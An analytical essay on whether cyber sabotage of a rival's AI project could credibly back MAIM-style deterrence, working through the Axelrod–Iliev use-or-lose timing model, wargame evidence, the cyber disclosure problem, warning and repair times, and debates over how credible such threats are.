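The public record probably makes cyber sabotage look more reliable than it is, because governments have more reason to talk about successes than failures. Caine described Cyber Command's role in the 2026 war after an operation that had gone well, and The Record reported that his account was the most open official acknowledgement up to then. A failed American attempt to use a relative of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear programme stayed out of the news for about five years (The Star's *US tried Stuxnet-style campaign against North Korea but failed* (2015)). It failed because agents couldn't reach the programme's isolated computers (IEEE Spectrum's *Stuxnet-Style Virus Failed to Infiltrate North Korea's Nuclear Program*).

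Such a bias can be large. If 39% of attacks succeed, and the public eventually hears about 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, then 72% of the known attacks will be successes. These reporting rates are also invented, and secrecy can instead hide successes. Victims may mistake covert sabotage for bad luck, and an attacker that wants to use the same method again will keep quiet. The fast16 malware dates from 2005, but researchers published their analysis of it only in 2026. Failures also become known when defenders have a reason to announce them, as Ukraine did after it stopped the scheduled attack on its grid in April 2022.

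Unused options also distort the record. Commanders tend to order the cyberattacks that look ready and drop the others, so even a complete list of attacks would show only how often the promising ones worked. Libya would not be on that list because nobody launched a cyberattack there, but a government that had promised to disable those radars by cyberattack on 19 March would have failed to do so.

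## Whether to use a capability now or hold it

A state with a working capability against an AI project can use it now or save it for a more important moment. MAIM requires the state to save it until the rival crosses the threshold. But the capability may stop working in the meantime, which gives the state a reason to attack early, known as use-or-lose pressure. In the best-known model of the choice, a state that holds out for the highest possible stakes can lose more than half of the capability's value. Waiting makes more sense in a race whose stakes rise every year, but only while they rise faster than the capability decays.

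### The Axelrod–Iliev model

The model comes from two University of Michigan researchers, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014). They compare choosing when to use a cyber capability to choosing when to use a double agent to mislead an enemy. The agent may be more useful if held for an important event, but the enemy may discover the agent first.

The holder of a capability faces the same decision every year, whether to use it or hold it. It knows this year's stakes, but for later years it knows only how likely each level is. Because it can't control the stakes, its best policy is to pick a minimum level and attack whenever the stakes reach it.

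| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | This year's stakes |
| T | The lowest stakes at which the holder attacks |
| Pr(s ≥ T) | The chance that the stakes reach T in a given year |
| G(T) | The average gain from an attack when the stakes are at least T |
| S (stealth) | The chance that a capability still works a year later if its holder uses it now |
| P (persistence) | The chance that it still works a year later if its holder doesn't use it |
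| w (discount rate) | What a gain of 1 next year is worth today |
| V | What the capability is worth to its holder, counting future years |

Axelrod and Iliev's threshold, T, is a cut-off that the attacker sets for itself, whereas MAIM's threshold is a point in the rival's AI development.

In a year when the stakes reach T, the holder attacks and gains G(T). It also has a chance S of still having a capability worth V next year, and that prospect is worth wSV today. In any other year it waits, gains nothing and has a chance P of keeping the capability, which is worth wPV today. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

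V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

V is on both sides because the holder will face the same decision next year. Moving every term that contains V to the left gives

V × [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)] = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T)

and dividing by the bracket gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

The numerator is the average gain per year while the capability works. The denominator is the rate at which the capability loses value. Its first term, 1 − wP, is the loss from the passage of time, and its second is the loss from the extra risk that an attack reveals the capability.

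Persistence and stealth both make a capability more valuable, but persistence raises the stakes needed to justify using it, while stealth lowers them. The holder of a capability that lasts well unused can wait for higher stakes, but has little reason to save one that survives use.

### The price of waiting for the highest stakes

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the model with a die, so each year's stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. They set w at 0.9 and assume that an attack halves the capability's chance of surviving the year, so S = P/2.

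Suppose P is 0.8, which makes S 0.4. A holder that attacks at 3 or above does so in four years out of six and gains 4.5 per attack on average. The formula then gives 3/0.52, or 5.77, and no other cut-off gives a higher value. A holder that waits for a 6 attacks in one year out of six, which gives 1/0.34, or 2.94.

| Attack when the stakes are at least | Value if P = 0.8 | Value if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
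| 1 | 5.47 | 4.52 |
| 2 | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 4.29 |
| 4 | 5.43 | 3.77 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 2.93 |
| 6 | 2.94 | 1.70 |

Axelrod and Iliev don't apply their model to threats, but in it, a government that promises to attack only at the highest stakes has to wait for a six. By keeping that promise, it gives up the difference between the best value in the column and the value in the bottom row, which is 49% of what the capability could be worth at P = 0.8 and 62% at P = 0.5. The chance of seeing a six while the capability still works is 50% if P is 0.8 and 29% if P is 0.5, so the government often never gets to attack. However, the model counts only the gains from attacks, so it leaves out the benefit of a threat that stops the rival without one.

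Stakes in international politics are less equal than the numbers on a die, because a few events matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev suggest replacing the six numbers with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and conclude that more skewed stakes call for a higher cut-off. They don't publish values for this version, but the same formula gives them.

| Attack when the stakes are at least | Value if P = 0.8 | Value if P = 0.5 |
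|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 19.2 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 20.3 | 14.1 |
| 16 | 20.0 | 12.8 |
| 32 | 15.7 | 9.1 |

At P = 0.8 the best cut-off is now 8, which is worth about 20.3, while waiting for 32 is worth 15.7. A holder that promises to wait for 32 therefore loses 23% of the value it could have had, down from 49%. At P = 0.5 the loss has fallen from 62% to 36%. Rare, very high stakes make waiting more worthwhile, but a holder that may also act at 8 or 16 still does better than one that has to wait for 32.

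Assuming that an attack only halves the capability's chance of survival is optimistic if the target is one alert AI company. Healey (2023) argues in *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing* that revealed capabilities usually fade slowly, but he accepts that "use it and lose it" is most accurate when the target is a single company or government department. Even then, he expects the defenders to need days or weeks to expel the intruder. That delay helps an attacker who wants to strike twice in one crisis, but not one who hopes to keep the capability until next year.

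With S = 0 and P = 0.8, the best cut-off in the skewed version rises to 16, and waiting for stakes of 32 loses only 13% of the capability's value. A single-use capability is worth saving for the highest stakes only if it has about a 95% chance of lasting each year unused. A new chain of four exploits has only about a 40% chance of lasting its first year, even before allowing for lost access. At that survival rate, waiting loses a third of the capability's value.

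The model also assumes that a lost capability can never be replaced. If the holder could replace it equally fast whether or not it had been used, P and S would be equal, the second part of the denominator would vanish, and the best policy would be to attack at every opportunity. This is close to the thinking behind persistent engagement. However, a company will harden its network after an attack, so the attacker will probably need longer to replace a capability it has used than one that expired unused.

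Axelrod and Iliev's benchmark for persistence now looks too high. They cite a finding that independent researchers had rediscovered only 3% to 5% of the vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox over three years, which would put P close to 1. Later studies found much higher rates, and rediscovery is only one way to lose a capability. But they correctly predicted that more bug-hunting would lower persistence, which lowers the best cut-off, so holders attack sooner. They were writing about the growing market in zero-days, and AI bug-finding has the same effect on a much larger scale. The market also adds to the pressure to attack early when a seller has several customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* points out that a buyer who doesn't know who else owns an exploit has an incentive to use it before somebody else wastes it.

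### Stuxnet and Saudi Aramco

Axelrod and Iliev think Stuxnet had low persistence and fairly good stealth. It depended on four zero-days, any of which someone else might have found, but it disguised its effects and escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high because delaying Iran's enrichment was worth most before Iran could build a nuclear weapon. In their model, these conditions make immediate use the best choice, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that Stuxnet was apparently used immediately.

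This is plausible but hard to test. Outsiders don't know when Stuxnet was ready, so they can't tell how long its makers held it. The makers added the zero-days only to later versions, so they at least didn't wait for a finished weapon. Axelrod and Iliev also note that the makers may have misjudged the gain, because they probably didn't expect the worm to escape. In their view, the escape did harm by breaking a precedent against industrial sabotage by code, but it also helped by warning operators in the United States and elsewhere that their equipment was vulnerable.

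Axelrod and Iliev's other main case is the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which they attribute to Iran. The malware reached 30,000 workstations but not the isolated networks that ran critical equipment. The company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days, so the attack had little stealth. They argue that Iran attacked anyway because the stakes were high after Stuxnet, when its leaders wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that they weren't passive. The code also contained mistakes, which suggested that the attack was carried out in haste.

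The argument is nearly circular, because the main evidence that Iran considered the stakes high is that it attacked. A belief that the capability would soon expire would explain the timing equally well. It is also uncertain whether Iran acted in haste, since Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) write in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* that the Iranian hackers had spent months inside Aramco's network before they struck. Because stakes, persistence and stealth can all be adjusted, the model can explain almost any attack date in hindsight. It is more useful for working out whether a change in one of them should lead an attacker to strike sooner or wait.

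### When the stakes rise every year

The original model treats each year's stakes as independent, so low stakes one year don't help predict the stakes the next. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that future stakes depend on present ones. They also find the idea of stakes too vague, since politicians in a polarised debate treat every situation as critical. Finally, they object that the model leaves out losses, such as the damage to relations between the United States and Germany after reports that American spies had hacked Angela Merkel's phone.

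In their version the attacker chooses a date, τ, and the attack is worth

V(τ) = (Pw)^τ × G(τ) + Σ wᵗ × [G(t) × S^(t−τ) + L(t) × (1 − S^(t−τ))]

where the sum covers every period *t* after τ. G(t) is the gain in that period, or the expected gain if it is uncertain, and L(t), a negative number, is the loss once the victim discovers the operation. The size of that loss depends partly on whether the victim can identify the attacker and has a suitable way to punish it, a problem that Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, treat in a separate model.

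Paulson and Griffin prove that if gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, an attacker should attack at once or never. Waiting can't help because it risks losing the capability without increasing the gain. Their formula wrongly applies this risk only to the first gain and not to later gains and losses. But if gains and losses are constant, correcting this doesn't change the rule, because waiting then shrinks every term in the same proportion and so can't make a bad attack worthwhile or a good one better.

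Paulson and Griffin also simulated gains that move up or down at random, running 10,000 trials of ten steps each. Large swings often made an early attack best, while small ones favoured a late attack. But they picked the best date in each trial after seeing how the gains had developed, so these results are less useful to a government, which has to decide without knowing that.

Axelrod and Iliev's most relevant case for an AI race is China's halt of rare earth exports in 2010. Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that September, and two weeks after the incident China stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need. China supplied 97% of the world's exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources, and China could not apply the same pressure again. Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too soon, since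 its dominance would probably have lasted for years. Paulson and Griffin reach the same conclusion by assuming that the gains from a cut-off were likely to grow. The latest possible date was best in about half of their trials when the gains had a four-in-five chance of increasing at each step.

The value of stopping an AI project should grow in a similar way as it gets closer to superintelligence, but sabotage capabilities decay much faster than a near-monopoly on minerals. Suppose that a capability works only once and that the gain from using it is multiplied by *g* each year. Waiting one year multiplies the expected value of the attack by

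g × w × P

so it pays to wait only if this product is greater than 1. With w = 0.9, the stakes have to grow by 39% a year to justify waiting if P is 0.8, and by 122% if P is 0.5.

All the numbers in the table are illustrative. In this example, stopping the project is worth 1 today, this value doubles every year, and the rival will cross MAIM's threshold in three years. In the last column, the rival improves its security each year, so the capability's chance of surviving falls from 80% in the first year to 50% in the second and 20% in the third.

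| Year of the attack | Value of stopping the project | Expected value today, P = 0.8 | Expected value today, P = 0.5 | Expected value today, P falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.44 | 0.90 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.07 | 0.81 | 1.30 |
| 3 (threshold) | 8 | 2.99 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

If the capability has an 80% chance of surviving each year, the state does best to keep its promise and wait for the threshold named in its threat. At 50%, it does best to attack immediately. If the rival's security improves, the best time to attack is after one year, two years before the threshold, and a state that waits for the threshold gets about a third of the value it would have got by attacking then.

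The last column is probably the most realistic, since developers plan their strongest protections for the period near the threshold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that covert sabotage may become less and less feasible as projects strengthen their security, and that threats would then depend on missiles. If a state expects to lose its means of sabotage, Hendrycks and colleagues' reasoning can justify acting before the threshold as well as after it.

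Use-or-lose pressure depends heavily on how long a state must hold its capability. If the state could build it a month before the crossing, very little would decay and the pressure would be weak. But the state would need to prepare very fast and have a good forecast of when the rival will cross.

Schramm, Alderson and colleagues (2012), in *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace*, add a second player who is looking for the same flaw. A weapon based on the flaw grows more damaging as its owner develops it, but becomes worthless if the other side finds the flaw first and fixes it. In one of their examples, the best time to attack is after five periods. They also calculate how much better at finding flaws a player must be to make up for a forced delay, such as a slow approval process. If the two players start out equally skilled, no improvement in skill can make up for a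 delay of more than nine periods. A state that must wait to attack until a rival crosses a threshold has imposed such a delay on itself. The nine periods can't be translated into months, because the model assumes that each side learns at once when the other has found the flaw, and real governments don't.

Nuclear weapons rarely create this difficulty, because a state can hide enough of them to retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

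V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the attacker's loss from the strike itself. If I is 0 and D is 100, the prize has to be worth 100 to justify a strike when π is 0.5, and 900 when π is 0.1. A well-hidden arsenal lowers π and so makes waiting safe for both sides. In the paper's model of a race to human-level AI, nobody can threaten such retaliation, and a player that waits does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so a worse catastrophe doesn't make players more cautious. The model concerns the decision to deploy AI, and a state that can sabotage its rival could do that instead of racing or waiting. But if the state is losing that ability, waiting isn't safe for it either.

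### How players and planners behave

Governments keep their decisions about cyberattacks secret, so some of the best evidence of how people handle a perishable capability comes from wargames. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on one with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in two crises with an equally strong neighbour. In the first, the neighbour took over a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

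Some teams received an exploit that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. They were told that it had a high probability of success, but that nobody knew how long it would remain available. Some teams learned that the neighbour had the same kind of exploit against them. Other teams were in both situations or neither.

| Teams | Used the exploit in the first crisis | Used the exploit in the second crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
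|---|---|---|---|
| Had an exploit, not vulnerable | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Had an exploit, also vulnerable | About half as many | 92% | 11% |
| Had no exploit | – | Over 30% wrote one into their plans anyway | 0% |

Most teams roughly followed Axelrod and Iliev's model, holding the exploit when the stakes were lower and using it when they were higher. Many teams that held it said they were saving it for later or feared nuclear retaliation. Yet nearly half of the teams that had an exploit and weren't vulnerable used it in the first crisis, when most teams still relied on diplomacy and sanctions. In both crises, the most common reason for using it was to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many players also thought a cyberattack was less likely to escalate the conflict than other options.

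Schneider and colleagues suggest that players found the exploit too valuable to leave unused, especially as it might not last. The game can't show how much the risk of losing it mattered, because no team received an exploit that was sure to last. The organisers also told players that the second crisis didn't depend on what they had done in the first, so teams didn't lose an exploit by using it early and had less reason to save it than a real government would.

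Overconfidence may matter more than the fear of losing the exploit. The descriptions of the exploit and of the vulnerability used nearly identical language about uncertainty, but players tended to trust their own exploit and play down the neighbour's. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second crisis described trying to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 19 combined the exploit with attacks by other means. In the timing model, a government that overestimates the damage its attack will do strikes too readily, while one that overestimates how long an unused capability will keep working waits too long and may lose it.

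The game had no live opponent, so teams never saw an exploit fail. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit far more powerful than a real one would probably be. The players were defending their country against invasion, a more immediate danger than a rival's research programme.

A later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the layout of a network affects the temptation to strike first. An attacker can be more confident of a large and lasting effect against a network that depends on a few central hubs than against a dispersed one with many alternative routes. By this reasoning, a rival would be more tempted to attack an AI project early if its training were concentrated in one building than if it were spread across several sites.

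Buchanan and Cunningham studied how early attackers have to act in a crisis between the United States and China, using official documents, leaders' statements and Chinese military writings. They conclude that an attacker who waits for the crisis before entering an important network is almost certainly too late. A Chinese military book from 2015 likewise says that an effective cyberattack needs ample preparation beforehand.

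The crisis also makes hidden access more likely to be found, because defenders expect spying and attacks and search their networks harder. P in the timing model therefore falls just as the stakes rise, whereas Axelrod and Iliev treat the two as independent. An attacker who sees the search begin has a strong reason to strike before it ends. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) similarly argues that cyber capabilities can relieve pressure in some geopolitical conditions but tempt states to attack early in an acute crisis.

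Finding the intruder can be dangerous too, because the victim can't easily tell a spy from a saboteur. In 1998, the US government discovered intruders in military logistics networks while tensions with Iraq were high. A general worried that they could disrupt a deployment, and agencies began preparing a response before investigators traced the break-in to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. According to Buchanan and Cunningham, such a discovery could lead to force if leaders feared an imminent attack or already had other reasons to fight. Leaders might instead hold back if they doubted that the intruder could do much harm or thought a war would be too damaging.

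Chinese scholars disagree about the danger. Some worry more about the incentive to use a capability before losing it than about victims misreading intrusions. Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment and Lyu Jinghua, a former Chinese colonel, wrote in a Chinese military journal that cyberspace would be one of the first places a conflict with the United States would begin, because cyber weapons are useful early. Liu Yangyue, of China's National University of Defense Technology, argues that states suffering cyberattacks don't necessarily assume the worst. Buchanan and Cunningham call their findings tentative. When they wrote in 2020, China and the United States had not had a military crisis since acquiring offensive cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s, and the evidence neither clearly supported the fear of accidental escalation nor disproved it.

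The threatened side can also feel use-or-lose pressure. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that a state may feel pressed to use its nuclear weapons early if it fears that cyber operations could disable them, regardless of how well those operations would work. An AI project that expects sabotage has a similar but weaker incentive to copy its weights to more sites, or hurry its most important training run, before the attack.

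## What unreliability does to a threat made in advance

A state that attacks early because its capability is expiring has given up on deterrence. If it waits instead, it has to persuade its rival that the capability exists. This is unusually hard with cyber weapons, because convincing evidence would usually also show the rival what to fix. The rival may therefore ignore a real threat, or be deterred by one the state can no longer carry out.

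### The disclosure problem

Suppose a government announces that it can delete every checkpoint of its rival's largest training run. The rival has little reason to believe this, since any government could say the same. If the government proves its claim by naming the storage system and describing its flaw, the rival will patch the system within hours. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, call this the cyber commitment problem.

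Other weapons have a milder form of the problem. Japan could not have used its planned attack on Pearl Harbor as a threat, because the United States would have dispersed its fleet. Nuclear weapons hardly have the problem. An enemy that knows where a country keeps its missiles still can't be sure of stopping every one, so the Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square. Hacking tools have the problem in its most severe form. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that Stuxnet took years to develop, while the patches came within weeks of its discovery. They conclude that cyber operations are "far better suited for winning than warning".

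They allow for some exceptions. A reputation for skill may discourage rivals in general, and the United States probably gained one from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Snowden's leaks, though it wanted neither. Such a reputation survives when a company patches its servers, but it doesn't show that American hackers can reach a particular Chinese cluster this month. A state can also reveal a weapon that the target can't remove quickly, such as an implant hidden in hardware. In a crisis, a state with an implant in a data centre's power equipment could demand a halt while the owner was still searching for the implant. The implant would be much less useful for a threat made a year in advance, because the owner would have a year to find it.

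Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about secret attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. The victim would go on making nuclear threats without knowing that its missiles might not launch. Under MAIM, the threatening state could make the same mistake without anyone having attacked it. If an AI company replaces its job scheduler for ordinary reasons, it may disable a foreign government's ability to sabotage it without either of them noticing.

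### When states reveal secret weapons

States sometimes reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, advise them to ask first how easily they could replace the capability and how easily the adversary could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command systems. The Soviet Union could apparently have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so Washington kept the programme secret. But in 1983 the Reagan administration revealed that it could listen to Soviet air defences, to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and changing procedures would have been expensive for the Soviet forces. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, similarly finds that states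 in long peacetime rivalries are more likely to signal a capability that they could duplicate and that the adversary might fail to counter.

By this standard, a state should usually hide its means of attacking an AI company. An exploit for the company's private training software is hard to replace, and the company can patch the flaw within days. Attacks on power or cooling are also risky to reveal. Although the equipment takes months to replace, the owner can protect it from hackers the same day by disconnecting its controls from the network. Disclosure makes the most sense for a state that uses AI to find bugs. If it can find a new exploit every week, it loses little by revealing one, provided that it keeps its access.

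Deception sometimes avoids the trade-off. In the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft worked while misleading it about how. By 1988 the CIA had seen no Soviet countermeasure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise recommends revealing what a weapon can do and hiding the technical details. A state that had broken into an AI company could prove it by quoting an engineer's private messages about a training run, without revealing how it got in. But the company would then search for the intruder, and unlike the Soviet engineers, it would have a good chance of fixing the problem without knowing the details.

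A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests that a state could make its cyber threats more believable by selectively revealing an individual exploit. Doing so might also make the sabotage less likely to succeed. In the earlier example with invented odds, three capabilities together had a 64% chance of success, given a 0.3 chance of a common-cause failure. Revealing one reduces this to 56%. If the company's search for other intruders raised the chance of a common-cause failure to 0.5, the chance of success would fall to 40%, about the same as with one hidden capability at the start.

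Even a believable threat may not change the rival's behaviour. *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) concludes that cyber power has limited value for coercion on its own and works better alongside other kinds of power. A commentary in War on the Rocks gives the usual reasons: cyberattacks rarely do great harm, attackers can't easily predict their effect on a given target at a given time, and demonstrating a capability can weaken it. It adds that coercion routinely fails whatever the tool, so critics shouldn't compare cyber threats with an ideal threat that always works.

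The lack of great harm matters less against an AI project, because a denial threat has to stop the project and needn't hurt the whole country, but the difficulty of timing matters more. In a later article, from 2019, Borghard and Lonergan argue that cyber operations are poor tools of escalation, according to the Saltzman Institute's summary. This raises another problem for MAIM. If a state begins MAIM's escalation ladder with cyberattacks, the rival may be unable to tell a deliberately mild warning from a serious attack that failed.

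### Warning time and repair time

To act at a threshold, a state has to notice that the rival has crossed it, decide to attack and repair whatever has stopped working. The time it has for repairs is

time for repairs = time from crossing to superintelligence − time to detect − time to decide

The table assumes four weeks for detection and two for the decision. Both figures are illustrative, and the repair times are rough values based on the evidence about exploits, access and lead times.

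| What has failed | Time to repair | If superintelligence takes 2 weeks | If it takes 3 months | If it takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Too late | In time | In time |
| A stolen password | Days | Too late | In time | In time |
| An exploit, with access intact | A week or more | Too late | Probably in time | In time |
| Access, after the company has found an intruder | About 3 months | Too late | Too late | In time |
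| Everything, because the project is new to the attacker | 1 to 3 years | Too late | Too late | Too late |

David Abecassis thinks recursion could take only days to weeks. If he is right, even a perfect capability may be useless, because in this example the order comes a month after the rival has finished. In his essay for MIRI, he writes that waiting to respond until automated researchers are deployed is about as late as a response could be. Hendrycks and Khoja expect recursion to take months to years, which would leave time to replace an exploit and perhaps to break in again. They add that if recursion proves too close to superintelligence, inspections could help states agree on earlier redlines.

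Nobody has observed a full recursion, so the dispute remains open. Delaney points out that if progress is too fast, China may not notice in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to threaten China. He thinks a pace in between, from months to years, would probably give China time to respond.

A state can avoid some of these delays by repairing its capability continually instead of waiting for the crossing. But it doesn't know in advance how long recursion will take. If it plans for a year and the rival needs only a month, it has no usable threat. Barnett and Scher add that governments may be too slow to develop the methods of sabotage at all.

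Detection may be the slowest step. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, data centres and computing power are unreliable measures of progress, because a better algorithm or a new way of using data can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model, having needed far fewer resources than its American competitors. A spy agency would also have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites. A state that feared sabotage would have strong reason to hide its progress or publish misleading information about it.

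Arnold's example of a false alarm is that China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service and the United States mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival has crossed the threshold. Spies report a crossing 80% of the time if it has happened, and 10% of the time if it hasn't. The chance that a report is true is then

P = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

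If the state attacked on such a report, it would be responding to a false alarm seven times in ten. It could wait for a second, independent report of the same quality, which would raise the chance of a real crossing to 77%. But if it always required two reports, it would miss 36% of real crossings and respond later to the others. A state whose capability works only once has another reason to wait, because if it uses that capability on a false alarm, it may be unable to respond to a real crossing.

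### The dispute over credibility

Abecassis lists seven conditions that a threat must meet to deter, and he doubts that MAIM meets them.

| Condition | Abecassis's doubts about MAIM |
|---|---|
| The rival has to cross the red line before it can do what others fear | Automated research is so close to superintelligence that it leaves little margin |
| Others can monitor the line | Even developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do |
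| Others can state the line clearly | The rival can advance in steps too small to justify an attack |
| The rival believes others have the means | Sabotage probably only delays a project |
| The rival believes others have the will | Open attacks, especially with missiles, risk escalation |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | A delay is a small cost compared with the chance of world dominance |
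| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may lead governments to take unusual risks |

Abecassis also finds part of the proposal circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. But a state that can't see its rival's progress without inspections doesn't know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis thinks such a state would have to threaten something easier to find, such as property unrelated to AI, and he expects states to resist the blackmail.

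Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND had made related objections a month earlier in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mazarr restates their argument in his 2026 essay. The three researchers think neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and they doubt that intelligence would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. A project that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack. The objection about hundreds of targets is weaker if one project is far ahead of the others, because an attacker might need to disable only that one.

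Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and conclude that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear retaliation nearly certain. The attacker may also be afraid to act. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could decide that stopping an American AI project wasn't worth the risk. If China also doubted that its attack would work, it would have even less reason to try.

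Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are applying the standards of retaliation to a threat of preemption. In their view, deterrence means shaping a rival's perception of risk, and exact redlines are only one way to do this. As an example, they say US generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what a jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but is probably more careful because of the risk.

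These examples show that a threat can deter when the redline is vague, but not that it can deter when the weapon might not work. Nobody doubts that American nuclear missiles or NATO's air defences can do serious damage. A rival facing a cyber threat to its AI project may doubt both that the threatening state will act and that the attack will succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat would be useful even if the rival carried on, because protecting the project would divert resources from research. CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, similarly suggests revealing secret capabilities selectively so that a rival spends money on defence. Such spending may slow the project, but it also improves the project's protection against the threatened attack.

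Delaney puts numbers on the whole chain of events, with the United States in the lead and China trying to stop it.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

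Multiplying the probabilities of the three claims gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent but admits that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

The 60% for China's attacks covers much more than hacking, including assassinations, missiles and nuclear explosions high above the United States. A successful cyberattack would probably delay a project by days to a few weeks, so cyberattacks alone would seldom cause the six-month delay Delaney requires. If their chance of doing so were 15%, with his other figures unchanged, his calculation would give about 6%. On the other hand, his calculation requires actual attacks. If the United States held back because it expected them, the threat would have worked, but the claim about a six-month delay would be false.

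### Whether a doubtful threat can deter

A rival may hold back even if sabotage might fail, as long as crossing the threshold looks like a bad bet. Let *B* be what superintelligence is worth to the rival, compared with stopping at the threshold, and let *C* be the cost of a successful attack. The attack succeeds with probability *p*. Since it may only cause a delay, the rival still has a chance *r* of getting the prize afterwards. Crossing the threshold is then worth

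(1 − p) × B + p × (r × B − C)

The threat deters the rival if this is less than zero, which requires

p > B / ((1 − r) × B + C)

The table sets the cost of an attack at 1 and shows how high the chance of success must be to deter the rival. "Never" means that even an attack certain to succeed wouldn't deter it.

| Value of the prize | If an attack ends the project for good | If the rival still has a 50% chance afterwards | If it still has an 80% chance |
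|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 40% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 67% | Never | Never |
| 10 | 91% | Never | Never |

A doubtful threat can therefore deter a rival that only moderately wants superintelligence. The single capability with invented odds of 39% would deter the rival in one of these 12 cases, and three capabilities with odds of 64% would do so in four. But if superintelligence is worth ten times the damage from an attack, the attack has to be very reliable and end the project permanently.

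The length of the delay an attack causes matters as much as its odds of success. A rival that loses three weeks of a nine-month lead will probably still reach superintelligence first. If a successful attack leaves the rival with an 80% chance of the prize, even a perfectly reliable threat can't deter it once the prize is worth 1.25 times the damage. The threatening state would then gain more from finding a way to cause a longer delay than from preparing more capabilities of the same kind.

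Rehman and colleagues in effect set *C* at zero. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a country loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. If so, the rival has nothing to lose by trying, and only an attack that was certain to end the project could deter it. This is a serious problem for a threat against all advanced AI development. It is less serious for MAIM, because the rival could comply by avoiding fully automated research and keep the rest of its programme, which an attack might damage.

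The rival may also fear what happens if it stops. If it expects others to build superintelligence instead, obeying has a cost too, which we can call *F*. The threat then has to meet a higher standard:

p > (B + F) / ((1 − r) × B + C)

If the prize and the loss from an attack are both worth 1 to the rival, and a successful attack ends its project for good, a threat needs a 50% chance of success to deter it. If the rival also fears losing the race, and that fear is worth 0.5, the required chance rises to 75%. If the fear is worth 1, no threat is enough. A state that threatens its rival while continuing its own race towards superintelligence therefore makes its threat less effective.

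A cautious rival, however, is easier to deter. Abecassis notes that governments often avoid risks even when the average outcome favours taking them. If the rival gave the losses from an attack double weight, the chance of success needed to deter it would fall from 50% to 33% in the basic case.

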